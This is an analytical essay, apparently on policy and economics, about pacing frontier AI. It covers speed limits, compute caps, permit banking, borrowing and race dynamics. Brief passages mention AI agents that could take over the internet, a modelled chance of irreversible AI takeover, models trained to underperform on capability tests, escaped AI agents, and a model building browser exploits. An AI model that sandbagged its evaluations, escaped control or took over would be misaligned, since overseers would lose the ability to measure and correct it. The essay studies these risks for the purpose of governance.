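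The fullest argument is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, another leading developer. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also worried that agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wants slower growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

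Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a speed limit. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic will start with its own 14-day wait.

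A wait of this kind slows the loop, but it doesn't limit how much stronger each new model can be.

### The case for limiting the level

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Häggström first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, then revised that to 85 when he read about the 14-day wait. His advice is "You need to stop the car!" Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, but that only helps if the driver can see the edge.

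Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project similarly argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the main goal should be to prevent anyone from building existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. This is a ceiling that rises as knowledge improves rather than on a schedule. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

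A government could set a ceiling on capability itself, for instance by banning the use in AI research of any model that scores above a fixed level on a benchmark. This requires reliable measurement, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Companies might also train models to underperform on the tests.

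Computing power is easier to count. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests holding the computing budget for AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. He would also seek an international ban until researchers have a science of building powerful AI safely, and points to a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would restrict the size of training runs. A fixed compute limit only roughly limits capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware.

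*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities. Unlike Westover's similar-sounding limit, this cap slows progress without setting a maximum level. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a company's total computing power grows that fast, 15% of it in two years will equal 94% of its total today.

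### Slowing most where capability is highest

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that combine concern about the speed of AI progress with concern about the level it reaches.

| Option | Example of the rule | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | The level, for a while |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | The speed |
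| Older models for research | AI research may use only models that finished training at least 9 months ago | The speed, most of all when growth is fast |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors must put a company's risk of existential catastrophe below 1% a month | The estimated risk |

The rule about older models automatically gets stricter as capability grows faster. If capability rises by 14 points a year on some index, researchers work with tools about 10 points behind the best, and doubling the growth rate doubles that gap.

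The group sees a drawback in fixed compute shares, which add most of their extra time while capability is relatively low. But it says, "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves AI. Going too quickly is more dangerous then, and extra time is more useful because stronger models can help with safety research.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has 12 months for two steps in capability, and that each step does less harm the longer it takes. The first does 12 units of harm divided by the number of months spent on it. The second does 48 units divided by its months, which is four times as much harm as the first at the same speed. Total harm then depends on how the developer divides the year between the two steps.

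| Months on first step | Months on second step | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |

The best division gives the second step twice as long. This assumes that haste makes a step more harmful, unlike in Jones's neutral case.

In August the AI Futures Project considered the risk limit the best of its options if a government could run it competently. But a monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk, which grows with each month of development. The group supposes that going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that a risk limit might reduce this chance to 40%, which it converts to an average of about 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months. If the limit slows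 development so that it takes 30 months, the total reaches about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would take a limit closer to 0.6% a month for each company.

By November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog against relying on this approach now. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, he says, so under commercial pressure auditors will probably approve models that they should block. Even with perfect auditors, measures to slow AI progress may work less well than expected if developers wait to use them until the dangerous level is close. He therefore wants restrictions to start before AI reaches that level.

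That doesn't refute the case for going slowest at the end, since progress can be slowed early and slowed most at the end, provided that early restrictions don't use up the available time. The August proposal would begin aggressive restrictions at roughly the point where AI fully automates coding. Group members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, though some members would start the restrictions immediately.

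### The case that slowing prolongs the danger

Slowing down would prolong any state risk, and several writers argue that a halt could also leave the world in a worse position when development resumes.

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which a pause would destroy, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, and compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out the fire you're burning in, in case you never get warm again. Grace's view seems stronger, since wolajacy concedes that the falling cost of computing would keep pushing AI forward in the long run, which suggests that a pause would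 cause a long delay but not a permanent one.

A burst of growth after the halt is a more serious problem. If companies keep building data centres during a pause, they accumulate what the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", computing power that could drive very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year, a two-year halt would end with about six times as much computing power as it began with. As with the pause in Gan's model, developers would in effect have banked growth. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint but lists these "overhangs" among the ways it could backfire, along with concentrated power and lost ground to authoritarian governments. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers steady slowing, or "flattening the curve", to a halt and restart.

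Rivals also limit how long one country can wait. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown could therefore gain about a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

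### How fast capability is rising, and whether it jumps

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, it fitted separate straight lines to two groups of record-setting models: 10 older models and 13 "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Scores rose by 6 points a year among the older models and 14 among the reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was nearly 5 points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

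Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of pace was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the capabilities of later models. On three measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The best predictions overall came from two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and growth two to three times faster after it. But several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate.

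The fourth measure, a set of programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Abilities that are harder to check may have grown more slowly, and these could include some dangerous ones.

There may have been another jump in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's September trend line projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The six-point gap is about five months of progress at the recent rate, but a single model at the edge of the expected range isn't strong evidence of a new trend. The comparison is also a little rough because Epoch has changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026,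 *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

A general score can also hide uneven progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when OpenAI's model set a record general score of 166, it scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering. A cap on the general score could let one dangerous skill advance well beyond the others.

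The industry's overall record can mislead about the cause of a jump. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at each company separately and found that each sped up once, with OpenAI's pace roughly doubling in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later, whereas others credit its acceleration to AI helping with the research. The cause matters for a speed limit because a new training method gives a single boost, while a loop in which AI improves AI could keep accelerating.

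Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmark trends suggest models can manage with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real capability, and any harm that depends on it, may therefore be lower than the index suggests. Epoch's data show how fast capability is rising, but because they don't measure harm, they can't show whether the danger comes from that speed.

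### When slowing down would reduce harm

Suppose defences trail capability and harm depends on the gap between them. Capability rises by 28 index points, either at 14 points a year for two years or at 7 points a year for four. The table compares total harm during the rise under different assumptions about what a new defence requires.

| What a defence against each level requires | Harm per year equals the gap: fast climb | Slow climb | Harm per year equals the gap squared: fast climb | Slow climb |
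|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of work | 14 | 14 | 98 | 49 |
| A model 7 points stronger | 14 | 28 | 98 | 196 |
| No defence is possible | 28 | 56 | 523 | 1,045 |

If defences take six months, the gap is 7 points in the fast climb and 3.5 in the slow one, but the slow climb lasts twice as long. When harm is proportional to the gap, these effects cancel, because each level spends six months undefended at either speed. Slowing down reduces harm only when defences need calendar time *and* a large gap is disproportionately dangerous. (It would also help if the extra time made people better at building defences, which the table leaves out.)

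If no defence is possible, harm continues after AI capabilities stop rising, and only capping them at a lower level can prevent it. The table therefore replaces a vague dispute about speed with questions about defences, research and overlapping advances, on which there is at least some evidence.

### Does a dangerous level become safe with time?

Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence of a delay in defence. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that the browser's developers had written but its users, who number over 200 million, hadn't yet received.

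Each of these weaknesses disappears for a user who installs the update, so the danger from any one of them passes with time. But the next repair starts another period in which users who haven't updated are exposed. A model at this level stays dangerous until developers can deliver updates faster than attackers can exploit the weaknesses they fix. Slower AI progress would help only if developers used the time to speed up their updates. The test shows what the model can do, but not how often criminals do it.

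Defenders get some warning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best downloadable model performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best restricted models did 6 to 7 months earlier. During those months, the companies that run the restricted models can still control who uses them. But the estimate does not measure how long defenders need. Half a year's warning only partly protects a bank that takes two years to replace old software.

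So far the damage seems limited. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Defences may have kept up, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. Four months is too short to tell which, and if attackers have been slow, the harm is still to come.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they criticise people who treat slower capability growth as the main protection. They would put more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, and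 into reforming institutions.

The argument that slow adoption makes AI progress safer is strongest for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as lost jobs. If employers take years to reorganise around AI, workers and governments get time to adapt even when capability jumps. The argument is weaker for harm done by a hacker or an escaped AI agent, because neither has to wait for an organisation to change. Slow organisations can make those dangers worse, because they are also slow to install defences.

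Evidence about hackers and jobs is little help in judging whether society could adapt to an AI that people can't control. Defenders can learn from a mistake after a hack. The AI Futures Project points out that people can't do this after an irreversible failure, so assessors would have to judge the risk in advance. This level of AI may become safe only when researchers solve a technical problem, and time helps only if they use it to find the solution.

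### Does safety research need time or stronger models?

Amodei thinks research on AI risks needed stronger models until recently and now needs more time. When activists called for a pause in 2023, he says, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

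If he is right, the form of the harm changed as AI advanced. A delay in 2023 would have belonged in the middle row of the table, where waiting only lengthens exposure, but a delay in 2026 belongs in the top row. The same reasoning could justify advancing again in a year, though, if researchers decide that the next problems appear only in stronger models.

Carlsmith adds that safety research takes time even if AI does most of it. Stronger models may do more per month, but they still need some months between one generation and the next. It is unclear how much current models can do. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research. The result suggests that safety research still depends on people and moves at their pace. But it comes from an early round of tests, and some safety work has answers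 that a computer can check, the kind of work AI does best.

Even if time is what researchers need, the current proposals might not provide much. The table gives several estimates of how long each proposal would delay a later stage of AI.

| Policy | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
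| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The estimates for 14 and 60 days come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Larsen and Dean made the estimate for the compute cap, and Lifland gives the rest. These estimates aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other three researchers belong to that project. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of wide ranges.

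The waits have so little effect because research continues with the best model already in use. At 14 points a year, a model from 60 days ago is only about 2 points behind, and one from 90 days ago is 3 or 4 points behind. None of the waits in the table comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The agency in his proposal could lengthen the wait, and in Westover's version the wait would be six months.

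Larsen and Dean doubt that even their year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy. Lifland doesn't believe researchers, even with AI's help, are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The dispute with Amodei is therefore partly about how hard the technical problem is, and benchmark scores can't settle that question.

### Are two advances riskier together than in sequence?

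If people can study one new model before the next arrives, they may catch problems they would miss in a rush. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, this corresponds to a ζ above 1.

OpenAI's hacking incident gives a rough idea of how long this kind of study takes. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July 2026, and the evaluation group METR published an investigation 36 days later, on 26 August. Developers released seven more models between 24 July and 13 August, according to Epoch's data. None set a new record, so the frontier didn't move, but METR's findings came too late to influence any of those releases.

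Speed can become much more dangerous once new models arrive faster than investigators can examine them. From September 2024 to June 2026, a model set a new record on Epoch's index every 53 days on average. A team that needed 36 days to examine each one would keep up easily. If records came twice as often, the team would be nearly four models behind after a year, and the backlog would keep growing. Harm would therefore rise slowly with speed up to one new model every 36 days, and steeply after that. A second team would raise this threshold, so hiring more investigators is a partial substitute for slowing down.

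But not every advance needs its own examination. If the same monitoring system catches misbehaviour in several models, developers can release them together without much extra risk. One advance can also protect against another, as when a model that finds weaknesses in software arrives alongside one that repairs them. Releasing the model that finds weaknesses first could be more dangerous than releasing both together.

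Past data can't easily show whether the speed of AI progress or the level reached is more dangerous, because capability has risen and accelerated at the same time. If AI-related incidents had multiplied since 2024, the cause could have been the higher level, the faster pace or the growing number of users. A slowdown would better separate the effects of speed and level, since growth would fall while capability stayed high. If incidents per user then declined within months, that would be evidence that people had been struggling with the pace. If incidents per user stayed the same, the level would look like the bigger problem, and slower progress would not be enough.

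## Which conditions of the permit results fail for AI

A government that had decided whether to limit the speed of AI progress or the level reached would still need something to issue permits for. The results on banking and borrowing depend on four assumptions that are doubtful for AI: permits are issued for whatever does the harm, every permit allows the same amount of it, no company can control the permit price, and firms discount the future roughly as society does.

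### What existing proposals would cap

The proposal closest to an ordinary permit scheme is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). Its permits cover the power a company uses for inference, or running finished models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think a cap on it would damage research. Companies get free permits each year and can sell or bank them, but the rules don't provide for borrowing.

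Bornstein and Bedi prove that a permit price makes companies use less computing. In their model, a company's best amount of computing is

[k / (a + b)]^(1/(k + 1))

where *a* is the cost of an operation, *b* is its permit price and *k* measures how quickly extra computing improves performance. If *k* and *a* are both 1, a permit price of 3 halves computing, from 1 to 0.5. The proof covers a single year, so it leaves out banking.

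It also treats each company's allocation as fixed, but the proposed allocation grows with how much computing the company does. A company that exactly matches the efficiency benchmark would get enough free permits to cover any growth. The scheme is therefore closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap, and there is no fixed total for banking to preserve.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes a cap on the computing power used in high-stakes training runs. Developers could trade permits, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of computing. Christoph doesn't say whether developers could save permits for later use, but the risk weighting would give them a reason to do so. Suppose a developer saves 100 permits while it needs two per unit, then improves its safeguards until it needs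 only one. It can now use 100 units of computing instead of 50, as if the permits had earned 100% interest. That seems a reasonable reward if the safeguards work.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, posted online in 2023, sets out a schedule that permits could follow, though it isn't itself a permit scheme. The largest training run anywhere could grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year, which is 58%, from 10^24 operations in 2022. The ceiling is about 6.3 × 10^24 for 2026 and reaches 10^26 in 2032. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations of training. Under this schedule, the release would have had to wait until March 2029.

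Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's rising limit, this schedule allows a form of banking but no borrowing, so a developer that trains nothing for three years can go straight to the fourth year's ceiling.

### Computing power is only part of capability

A ton of carbon dioxide adds the same amount to the stock whoever emits it, but the amount of capability a computing operation adds changes as algorithms improve. Christoph concedes the general point that "compute is not harm."

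The computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, according to the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. It then compares models of different sizes within three families of Llama models, each trained by a single method, to estimate how much capability extra computing adds. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, of which about 0.3 would have come without any increase in computing. A freeze on training compute would therefore have prevented less than half of the growth.

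Estimates of the yearly improvement range from none to fiftyfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress when they trained small models using public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the test left out companies' secret methods and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

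The 2023 proposal tries to allow for algorithmic progress by counting "effective computing", which means operations adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed for some result, a run that uses it counts double. The table shows how much this adjustment matters under the 0.2 OOMs limit.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective computing if permits count raw operations | Change in raw operations if permits count effective computing |
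|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 times a year | +58% |
| 1.9-fold | 3 times a year | −17% |
| 6-fold | 9.5 times a year | −74% |
| 50-fold | 79 times a year | −97% |

At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, permits for raw operations would let effective computing grow almost tenfold a year. Permits for effective computing would force developers to shrink their largest runs by three quarters every year. The regulator would have to choose a figure in this range, and that choice would probably matter more than any rule on banking.

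More recent evidence also points to algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

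Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, but it doesn't capture what the model learns later. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 137, so a loss limit would have blocked it before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

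Companies could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable but have infinite measured loss because it never produced the letter Z. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude, but not necessarily subtler ones.

They also describe what amounts to an unofficial bank. Under a loss limit, researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that their companies couldn't yet use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, all of those algorithms could go into the next model at once. At a sixfold gain per year, one year of unused progress is worth nearly four years of growth at 0.2 OOMs a year. (Progress might slow if researchers couldn't test their ideas in large runs.)

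No rule about moving permits between periods would fix this, because developers can save algorithms without any permits. Permit interest changes only the return on saved permits, and a ban on banking would cancel unused permits but leave the algorithms untouched. A limit on how much capability can rise in one period, kept in place after the cap loosens, would at least slow the release of saved algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, though they support a loss limit even without that restriction.

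### A permit may allow more growth in one year than in another

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single loss limit with several measures, including a capability score for finished models. Such a score is closer to whatever causes the harm, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. A permit for one point of growth might allow a trivial improvement at one level and a dangerous one at another. If so, exchanging permits one for one between years wouldn't exchange equal amounts of growth.

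Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A permit for a fall of 0.022 in loss would have covered a year of progress in 2024 but only about seven weeks in mid-2026.

Anyone can count operations, so permits for computing avoid that problem. But the government can write a growth schedule in ratios or in operations, and banking affects the two very differently. Suppose a developer's largest training run is 100 units, and the ceiling rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. One year's allowance multiplies the run by about 1.6, to 160 units, and four years' allowance used at once multiplies it by about 6.3, to 630 units.

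Each ratio permit lets the developer multiply its largest run by 1.6 and then repeat runs of that size. The government issues enough operations permits each year for one run at the ceiling, and that run uses them up. The table gives the largest run the developer can carry out each year.

| How the developer uses four years' permits | Ratio permits | Operations permits |
|---|---|---|
| One year's permits each year | 158, 251, 398, 631 | 158, 251, 398, 631 |
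| Saves them all for year 4 | 100, 100, 100, 631 | 0, 0, 0, 1,439 |
| Borrows them all in year 1 | 631, 631, 631, 631 | 1,439, 0, 0, 0 |

Ratio permits lead to the same ceiling in year 4 in every case. Operations permits don't, because a developer that saves them can put four years' computing into one run of 1,439 units, which the schedule wouldn't allow until year 6. Four small training runs don't produce the same model as one large run, whereas four small plants can do as much harm as one large plant that emits the same total carbon dioxide.

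Pooling permits may be even more attractive than the table suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help more in larger runs. In an invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

Trading ratio permits between developers can change the harm, as in the case of the power plant upwind of the city. A permit adds 58 units to a run of 100 but only 5.8 to a run of 10, so it is worth more to the developer with the largest run. If five developers each get one permit a year, that developer can buy the other four and make its next run ten times larger. The largest run then grows in one year by as much as the developer's own permits would have allowed in five, though the total number of permits hasn't changed.

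A limit on use solves most of this. If no run can exceed the current year's ceiling, developers can save operations permits or buy ratio permits without getting ahead of the schedule. A developer could still jump from 100 to 631 in year 4, so if sudden growth is the danger, the government should also limit the increase from one run to the next.

Permit interest is the wrong tool here, because saved operations permits would have to lose all their value to hold the year 4 run to 631, which is the same as a ban on banking. A ban would keep developers on schedule, but it would also push them to train a large model every year to avoid losing their permits.

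### When a few companies hold most of the permits

Thousands of firms can trade carbon permits, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Bornstein and Bedi call the market an oligopoly. A company with a large share of the market can influence the permit price.

In *Market Power, Intertemporal Permits Trading, and Economic Efficiency*, Jiang, Feng and Li modelled a large seller of permits and a smaller buyer that takes the price as given. The seller holds back permits to raise the price. Banking and borrowing reduce the resulting inefficiency but don't eliminate it.

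Suppose the seller receives 70 permits in one period and 30 in the next, needs none itself, and nobody discounts the future. The buyer's marginal abatement cost is 100 minus its emissions, so selling *x* permits brings in *x* × (100 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 50. If permits expire, the seller sells 50, leaves 20 unused, and later sells 30. If it can bank permits, it carries the 20 over and sells 50 in each period. The buyer's total abatement cost falls from 3,700 to 2,500. Part of that reduction comes from using 20 permits that would otherwise have expired, and in an AI scheme those permits would mean more growth.

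In Jiang and colleagues' model, the price follows the Hotelling rule when firms can bank and borrow, even though one firm controls the market. A regulator therefore couldn't take a steadily rising price as evidence of competition.

Results for banking are more mixed in other models. As Jiang and colleagues summarise them, Hagem and Westskog found in 1998 that a dominant firm distorts the division of abatement between firms when they can bank and borrow. In 2008 they found that it distorts the timing of abatement when firms can bank but not borrow. Liski and Montero found that a large firm that receives no stock of permits builds up its bank along the competitive price path. They later found that a large firm could manipulate the market for immediate delivery, but that contracts for future delivery reduced its power.

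The firms in Jiang and colleagues' model take the price of their product as given, so neither gains by weakening the other. AI developers compete directly, and one might buy permits just to stop a rival from training. Banking makes this cheaper because the buyer can later use or sell permits that would otherwise expire.

Paying interest on banked permits would further reward a company that hoards them. Banning banking would make hoarding more expensive, though a rich company might still pay to block a rival for a year. A better remedy is to limit how many permits one company can hold, including banked ones. The limit would be hard to set, since a leading developer might need a third of all permits for its own training.

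### Whether a race makes developers want to borrow

Permit interest at the developers' discount rate can cancel ordinary impatience, and the formula for *r* adjusts for firms that discount more heavily than society. But a company that might lose a race has a reason to hurry besides impatience.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the risk of disaster. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win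 (UChicago Harris, 2026).

The model doesn't include permits, but it suggests that developers would value early growth more than society does. Suppose a developer discounts at 10% and sees a 30% chance each year that a rival will win first. A prize of 100 next year is worth 64 today (0.7 × 100/1.1), so in effect the developer discounts at 57%. Society doesn't lose the prize when a different company wins it. To cancel this impatience, the interest rate on permits would have to be about 57% instead of 10%.

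Even that may not be enough, because each developer's choice depends on its rival's. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both wait, they are equally likely to win, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If one borrows permits while its rival waits, the borrower will win unless there is a catastrophe, but the risk rises to 35%. If both borrow, the risk is also 35%, and they are equally likely to win. A catastrophe costs each developer 100, whoever causes it. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, after repaying any permits it borrowed.

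| | Rival waits | Rival borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 20 | −35 |
| Developer borrows | 30 | −2.5 |

Each developer does better by borrowing whatever its rival does, so both borrow and each expects to lose 2.5. A developer with no rival would wait, because waiting gives it 60 and borrowing gives it 30.

Suppose permits will cost 50 each when the debt is due, each developer can borrow one, and borrowers repay only if there is no catastrophe. The interest rate must exceed 31% to deter a developer from borrowing if its rival waits, and 100% if its rival borrows. Between those rates, both might wait or both might borrow, depending on what each expects the other to do.

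Charging interest on borrowed permits also works only if the winner of the race cares about its debt. A company that has built AGI may need no more permits, or may be too powerful for a government to enforce the debt. No interest rate would deter such a company, so a ban on borrowing is safer. For the ban to work, the government should require developers to hold permits before a training run begins, because a developer that can hand them in at the end of the year might finish the race first. A limit on banking permits would make little difference, since racing developers have little reason to save them.

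Models differ on whether greater danger would stop the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy AGI as quickly as possible despite expected losses. But in a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, high risk rules out perpetual racing. In the example above, if borrowing raised the risk to 50% instead of 35%, a developer would wait if it expected its rival to wait, but would still borrow if it expected its rival to borrow.

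A little evidence suggests that developers don't always take the earliest growth available. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about AI improving itself. A short delay by one company doesn't show what the company would do if it were about to lose.

Changing the prize could work better than changing the permit rules. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first, and that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment. If the two developers in the example had to split the prize equally, a developer that borrowed while its rival waited would get −2.5 instead of 30, so it would wait too.

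The race also complicates the problem of market power. More companies would make the permit market more competitive, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model they would also make the race more dangerous. When there are few companies, a tight cap on computing isn't always safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the model, but UChicago Harris explains that they can also improve safety in a market with few firms, because each firm can do more safety work. A cap on all computing could therefore lead developers to cut their safety research. To avoid this, the government should require permits only for computing that raises capability, although it would then have to check that developers weren't relabelling capability research as safety work.
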